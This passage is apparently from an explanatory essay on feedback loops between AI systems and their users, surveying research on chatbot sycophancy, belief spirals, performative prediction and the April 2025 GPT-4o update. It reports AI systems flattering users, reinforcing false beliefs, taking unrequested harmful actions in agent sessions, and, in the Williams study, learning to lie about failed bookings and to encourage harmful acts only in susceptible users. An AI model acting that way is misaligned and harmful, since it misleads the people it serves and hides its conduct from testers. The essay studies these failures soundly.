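Many users had also abandoned the older safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were tempted to bypass the checks. For these people, the alternative to auto mode was no check, so they could take more risks and still be safer than before.

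Anthropic has compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions, which should include some of the effects of bolder behaviour. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product.

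A better measure of the offset would compare total harm per user per month before and after the change of default, weighting each incident by its severity. Counting harm per session could miss bolder use that shows up as more sessions, and counting incidents without weighting them could miss the move to riskier tasks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they will now have less regular practice at reviewing.

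## How chatbots and users change each other over long use

Programmers can often find out whether an AI's code works by running it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a colleague dislikes them has no such test, and the chatbot has only the user's account of events. A common fault in such conversations is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

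Sycophancy can grow as a conversation goes on. Suppose Nina suspects that a colleague wants her out of her job:

1. She tells a chatbot that he left her out of a meeting and asks whether she is right to worry.
2. The chatbot partly agrees, and says he may have done it on purpose.
3. Nina becomes more confident. She describes other slights, but doesn't mention the week he covered for her.
4. The chatbot now has several slights to go on and nothing in the colleague's favour, so it agrees more strongly.
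5. Nina becomes more confident again, and her next message is even more one-sided.

If a chatbot's first reply makes a user 5 percentage points more confident, and each later reply adds 80% as much as the one before, the total increase approaches 25 points over a long conversation (5/(1 − 0.8)). A static test that scores only the reply to the user's first message measures just the first 5 points.

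Testing a later message wouldn't necessarily help. After ten messages about slights, a fair-minded friend who had heard only Nina's account might also conclude that the colleague disliked her. The tenth reply can be reasonable given the conversation so far, even though earlier replies helped make that conversation one-sided.

### How agreeable chatbots are in a single reply

Static tests can still measure how agreeable chatbots are to begin with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of prompts in which people asked for advice or described things they had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than humans did.

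For one set of prompts, Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

A chatbot can flatter someone while disagreeing with them, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy. It is harder to detect than agreement with a false fact because there is usually no official answer to who was right in a quarrel.

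### A mathematical model of a belief spiral

Some people have left long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. They built a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons well.

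The user in their model is Bayesian, which means that she changes her confidence by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. In their example she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out 50% sure of each answer. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
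2. The chatbot finds two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If vaccines were dangerous, it would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In a share π of rounds it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. In the other rounds it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
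4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The user assumes the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth, so she thinks a report of danger is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, each report of danger multiplies her odds (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety) by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5.

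| Reports of danger in a row | Odds | Confidence that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 12 | 130 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood. She reaches that level once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. This is unlikely with an impartial chatbot, because 60% of its reports point to safety. The chance that she ever hears that many more reports of danger is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

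With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance of hearing about danger depends on what she already believes. If she is sure of danger with probability p, the next report points to danger with probability

0.4(1 − π) + πp.

Suppose half the replies are sycophantic. At the start, the next report has a 45% chance of pointing to danger, so her belief will probably move towards the truth. If she happens to hear three reports of danger in a row, the chance that the next one also points to danger rises to 59%, and her belief will probably move further from the truth.

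Her doubt tends to fade below a tipping point and grow above it. The tipping point is where the two kinds of report are equally likely, at p = 0.4 + 0.1/π. When half the replies are sycophantic, this is 60%, which she can reach after a single report. The Millennium Bridge had no such tipping point, because with enough people on the deck, a sway of any size would grow.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps, but it can still choose which true fact to report. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports her (1 − 0.6²). If she says they are safe, a sycophantic chatbot mentions danger only when both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time. The tipping points are then higher:

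| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues cite a rough 2025 estimate that 50–70% of leading models' replies were sycophantic. Sycophancy makes spirals more likely even without a tipping point, because it prolongs a run of bad luck.

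The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals became significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half the simulated users spiralled, because they got no real information from the replies and became certain of whatever they happened to say first.

For comparison, another simulated chatbot made things up just as often but ignored the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every level, so false information alone can't explain the result. Much of the harm comes from how the chatbot responds to what the user has just said.

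### The assumption that matters most

The user's main mistake is assuming the chatbot is impartial. She treats each reply as new evidence, although many only echo her last message.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She spiralled much less often, but the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she soon noticed the flattery and discounted the chatbot's replies.

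To see why she is so much safer, suppose there are 1,000 worlds where vaccines are dangerous and 1,000 where they are safe, with one such user in each. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, vaccines really are dangerous in at least 99% of the worlds where she becomes 99% sure of it. At most 1,000 users can be right about the danger, so at most about 10 of the 1,000 users in the safe worlds can be wrongly sure of it. Her risk of a spiral, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, is therefore at most about 1%.

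So the "ideal Bayesians" of the title are in serious danger only if they are wrong about the chatbot. But even a small risk matters when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Some of the results for the informed user are also awkward for developers. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled her more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention.

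Real people may also do worse than the informed user. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases were in the news, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. But the user in the model has no source of information besides the chatbot, whereas Nina could ask someone else at work, whose answer wouldn't depend on what she had told the chatbot.

### How a small bias grew between people and AI

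*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to an AI system and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time.

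The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. Alone, they chose "sad" 50% of the time. With the classifier, they gave their own answer for each group, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Even the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's became more biased, with "sad" rising to 56% on average and to 61% in the last of six blocks of trials.

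When people saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, their own answers did not change significantly (50.6% before, 51.5% during). The classifier had exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the faces don't predict which answer people will give, a classifier can be right slightly more often by choosing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the classifier on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and finding that it then called every group of faces sad.

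Participants' beliefs about the classifier also affected their choices. By the last block, those who believed it was another person chose "sad" 55% of the time, compared with 61% for those who knew it was an AI.

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by 25 points shifted people's estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

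In the first experiment, the bias roughly doubled, from 3 points in the first group of people to 6 in the last, which suggests a loop gain of about 2. That estimate is very uncertain, because the starting bias could have been anywhere from 1 to 6 points. The researchers also didn't retrain the classifier on the new answers, so the bias went round the loop only once.

None of these systems was a chatbot or adjusted its answers to the user. Like the treadmill tests of walkers, the experiments measured how people respond to a system that doesn't adapt to them.

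### Trials of sycophantic advice

Cheng and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person who posted about it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

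Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising:

| Experiment | People | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
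| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. People know more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one, so advice may change their minds less.

A friendly tone made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI, so making a chatbot sound more neutral or labelling it clearly would probably not help much. But sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This fits the mathematical model, in which most of the harm comes from users trusting the chatbot to be impartial.

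Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). That version also reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may be one way they made people less willing to apologise.

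Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the difference between the groups must come from the replies. But every participant got advice of one kind or the other, so part of the difference could come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves. In the live chat, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been in the wrong, so some of those doubts may have been unjustified. The experiment also measured people's intentions right after the chat, and some may have apologised the next day anyway.

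### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that does harm.

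The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences were 0.07 and 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. But this analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which depended on the chatbot version they had. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one.

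Adjusting for daily usage time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may be keener on it than someone who talks to it for ten minutes, because talking encourages longer use. Comparing these two people can make voice look safer than it is. In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

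The more consistent finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But these people chose how much to use it, so heavier use could be a cause of their problems or a result of them.

Finding no effect from voice or topic doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't compare using one with not using one. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, far less than in the cases that worry people. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any rise during that week.

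### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 statement about users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

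OpenAI's example could involve either of two faults. The model might handle long texts less well, which a tester could find by giving it a long conversation written in advance. Or the user and the model might have influenced each other, as Nina and her chatbot did, and a tester using a prewritten conversation could easily miss that.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses in OpenAI's tests improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These percentages don't show how often the model still fails, because a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% safe responses to 70%, or from 70% to 97%.

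### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read them. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

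| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking for personal advice.

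When a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude had agreed with them too readily. It rarely invented facts. In the worst cases, it treated everyday events as proof that someone was being stalked or spied on. The distortion grew during most of these conversations because users looked for agreement, got it and built on it, as in Nina's case. But conversations in which people handed over moral judgements or decisions were mostly stable. These users kept coming back with new questions but didn't necessarily hand over more each time.

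Rates this low are sensitive to classifier mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be errors. Its ratings were usually within one severity level of human ratings, which isn't precise enough to rule out that error rate. The study could also have missed a lot of harm, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately. If someone followed Claude's advice and regretted it a week later, the researchers would know only if the person said so in the same conversation.

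They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values, and many of these users had expressed regret.

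People can't give a conversation a lower rating for misleading them if they don't know it misled them. Training a model on such ratings could make it more sycophantic, which is one explanation for the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise came around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

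### Do long conversations cause trouble or attract it?

People who are already lonely or in crisis may have more reason to talk to a chatbot for hours. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are in crisis, and 40 of those 100 have very long conversations, as do 45 of the other 900. Then 47% of the people in very long conversations (40 of 85) are in crisis, compared with 10% of all users, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

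This could explain much of what Fang and colleagues found about heavy users, and why Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential among vulnerable people. It can't explain the results of the sycophantic-advice trials, because the researchers assigned replies at random. The evidence that a sycophantic reply changes people's judgement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that months of chatbot use make them lonely or deluded.

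Both explanations can be true. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, then see less of their friends because they spend their evenings talking to it. And if people in crisis have the longest conversations, they are also the most exposed to any fault that gets worse as a conversation goes on. A developer can learn little about people in crisis from a trial of mostly healthy volunteers who chat for five minutes a day.

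Following the same people for months would show whether loneliness or heavy use came first. It would not rule out that something else, such as losing a job, caused both.

Random assignment is more reliable, but researchers can't easily order people to talk to a chatbot for three hours a day. They could instead show a randomly chosen half of users a reminder to take a break. If the reminder cut average use from 20 minutes a day to 15, and loneliness in that group fell by 0.05 points, each daily minute of use would account for about 0.01 points. This works only if the reminder has no effect on loneliness other than by reducing use. Adding a group with no access to a chatbot would also let researchers measure the effect of using one at all.

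To study the loop, a developer could take conversations that reach, say, their 20th message and randomly switch half of them to a less sycophantic model. Users in both groups would already have chosen to have a long conversation, so later differences between the groups would come from the switch. Researchers could check whether users' later messages became less one-sided and, with their consent, ask them a month later what they believed and what they had done about it. Nobody would get a more sycophantic chatbot than the one they were already using.

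## How systems learn from behaviour they caused

A chatbot's reply can change the user's next message within a minute. Training creates a slower feedback loop, in which a developer releases a system, people respond to it, and the developer trains the next version on records of their responses. If the system has changed how people behave, the next version learns from behaviour that the system helped to cause.

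*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges the riskier ones a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. When it retrains its model on those loans, the new data seem to confirm the old forecasts. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Traffic forecasts can do this by changing where people drive, and recommendations by changing what people like.

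### Why a stable forecast may not be the best one

In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model with the smallest average loss on a fixed set of data. The loss measures how wrong the model is about one case. Write θ for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, z for a case and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using the model θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

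PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model again. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A version of their coin-tossing example shows how these can differ. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast 50%, and each percentage point the bank adds to its forecast raises the default rate by 0.2 points. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and each borrower's outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment).

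| Forecast | Borrowers who default | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, from data before the bank used the model | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75%, the stable point | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83%, the best point | 77% | 0.183 |

A forecast of 75% is exactly right, so retraining doesn't change it. A forecast of 83% is more than 6 points too high, but its average loss is lower because it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the group more predictable. "Best" here means best for the model's score, and the borrowers would prefer the bank to forecast 50%.

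### When repeated retraining settles

Suppose a website forecasts a street market's attendance in thousands, and the forecast attracts visitors. A forecast of θ leads to an average attendance of 10 + εθ, where ε is the number of extra visitors for each visitor forecast. The website starts with a forecast of 10 and each week replaces it with the average attendance that the previous forecast produced.

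| ε | First five forecasts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4, 41.0 | Settles slowly at 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | Grows by 10 each time |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | Grows faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | Settles at 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | Alternates for ever |

A stable forecast must satisfy θ = 10 + εθ, so θ = 10/(1 − ε), which is 20 when ε is 0.5. When ε is 1, no number satisfies the equation. In the last two rows, the forecast discourages people from coming, perhaps because they dislike crowds. In this example, the stable forecast is also the best one, because the forecast changes the average attendance but not how much attendance varies around it.

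Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε, sensitivity | The most that the data can move when the model's parameters, θ, move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that you would have to move the points in one to turn it into the other. |
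| γ, strong convexity | The least that the loss curves upwards. If the parameters move a distance d from their best values for a given set of data, the loss rises by at least ½γd². |
| β, joint smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or the data move by one unit. |

To see why, suppose two versions of a model differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.8, at most about a tenth of the difference remains after ten rounds. With squared error, as in the market example, γ and β are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1.

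If the loss is also not too sensitive to the data, the stable point can't be far from the best point. The gap is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

Above the threshold, retraining sometimes fails to settle. Without strong convexity, it can fail no matter how weakly people respond. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the loss is a straight line, so even a slight slope puts the best model at one end of its range, and retraining alternates between the two ends for ever. Sudden responses can also cause problems. If every driver avoids a road whenever an app forecasts a jam and takes it whenever the app forecasts clear traffic, their response makes every forecast wrong.

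Developers can't easily check whether a chatbot meets these conditions. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, but a developer would still need to know how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records in their simulations but had to assume how applicants would react to the model. The theory also doesn't explain people's reactions. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that it assumes these reactions change smoothly, whereas related theories model what people want.

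A more serious limitation is that the distribution map must stay the same over time, so releasing the same model twice must produce the same data both times. The drivers who borrowed Teslas for a month learned to ignore the silent reminders, so their response to the same reminders changed. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year may likewise respond differently from a new user, even if the model hasn't changed.

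### How far the likeness to the bridge goes

In the market example, ε is the loop gain. The forecast settles at 10/(1 − ε), the same formula as for any other closed loop. The point ε = 1 is the same kind of boundary as the critical number of walkers.

Each extra walker brought the bridge closer to instability, but extra borrowers don't necessarily do the same to a bank's model. ε is the same for a thousand borrowers as for a million if their average response to a forecast is the same. It would rise if a larger share of borrowers responded, or if they responded more strongly.

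The developer also has more control than the bridge's engineers had, because a forecast changes only when someone retrains the model, whereas walkers react to the deck with every step. Changing the forecast by less at each retraining can also help. If the website moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest attendance figure, the alternating forecasts at ε = −1 settle immediately at 5. At ε = 1.2, smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it.

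Stability is also less valuable in a forecast than in a footbridge. People want a bridge deck to stay still, but a forecast is stable whenever it matches the results it causes, even if a different forecast would have led to better ones. In the loan example, the bank's forecast is stable when 75% of borrowers default, but only 70% would have defaulted if the bank had forecast 50%.

### What economists already knew

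In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a similar problem with the models governments used to compare economic policies. These models summarise how people have decided what to buy, produce and invest. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour the models describe.

One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A business that can charge more for its product doesn't know at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected, and they expect 2%. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% higher. An economist might conclude from these years that the country can have 1% more output if it accepts 4% inflation. But if the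 government keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

Lucas accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts, but he thought this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. This was partly because forecasters kept refitting them to recent data, which he took as a sign that the relationships in the models were drifting. Perdomo and colleagues are more optimistic about retraining, because under the right conditions it leads to a stable point.

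Lucas's warning still applies once a model's forecasts match the outcomes they produce. When the market forecast has settled at 20, every new record has a forecast of 20, and attendance averages 20. No amount of this data can show how many people would come if the forecast were 12. The earlier records can, because the forecast varied. A forecast of 10 brought 15 visitors and a forecast of 15 brought 17.5, so raising the forecast by one brought half a visitor more on average. A developer who keeps only the latest data, or doesn't record which model version produced which data, loses this information.

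Lucas also argued that people's responses are easier to predict when the government follows rules they understand. Users who understand a recommender system's rules can also use them to steer it.

### People who click to steer a recommender

A music service usually treats a "like" as a sign that the listener enjoyed the song. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also use likes to influence what they hear later, in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built their own music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions, and the player chose songs at random regardless of what the person did.

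The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants in each half that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the remainder nothing new.

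Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more information, instead of listening to the ones they enjoyed.

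Some of the difference between 11.7 and 6.4 may come from people following what sounded like an instruction. If they were trying to steer the algorithm, the information about it should have had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations from it, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. The effect of promising people recommendations is more convincing evidence of steering, because the promise contained no hint about how to behave.

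About 47% of participants said afterwards that they steer recommenders in everyday life. This figure is rough, because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers and the results varied widely over ten attempts. One participant said they had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others said they avoid liking songs they enjoy, so that the service won't fill their feed with similar ones.

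When users try to correct an algorithm's choices, it becomes harder to interpret an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Cen and colleagues point out that likes could rise under a new algorithm because people enjoy its choices less and are trying to correct them. If the company then trains the algorithm on those likes, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what people enjoy.

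### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Chatbot developers can also train on ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new conversations.

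| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Someone in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage them |
| The tool for booking a flight fails, but the user can't see this | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers |
| Someone asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

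The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy-style chats, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

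Suppose 70% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up to good advice and 20% give one to harmful encouragement, while among susceptible users the figures are 30% and 90%.

| Whom the model encourages | Thumbs-up from all users |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 69.2% |
| Everyone | 21.4% |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the model's average rating, but encouraging only susceptible users raises it slightly. Training that rewards a higher average can therefore produce this selective encouragement, although 98% of users never see it. A tester who talks to the model as an ordinary user won't see it either.

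Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were the same as before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking.

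The study's weak point is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the scenario with undecided users is unrealistic. The results show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it would happen with real people.

Later studies of real people support the main assumption that people sometimes give higher ratings to replies that harm them. Both the trials by Cheng and colleagues and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed showed signs of this. In 2025, OpenAI also reported a problem with a chatbot it had trained partly on real users' ratings.

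### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
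|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Decided that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its full account |

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations.

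Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory also made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave the signals, but a calculation shows how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65.

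OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

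Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

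### Which part was a loop

OpenAI trained the new model partly on users' ratings of earlier replies, so a feedback loop through training was part of the cause. But the evidence covers only one cycle of that loop. For the loop to amplify itself, the flattering model would have had to attract more ratings in favour of flattery, and OpenAI would have had to train another version on them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It has also not published evidence that users had changed what they said to the model or how they rated it.

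The problem went unnoticed before release mainly because there was no test for it. A static test with a few hundred prompts, such as the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used, would probably have revealed a change this large.

The A/B test failed for a different reason. Real people took part and could respond to the model as they liked, but the results included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A model that learns to win approval will look better on a test that measures approval.

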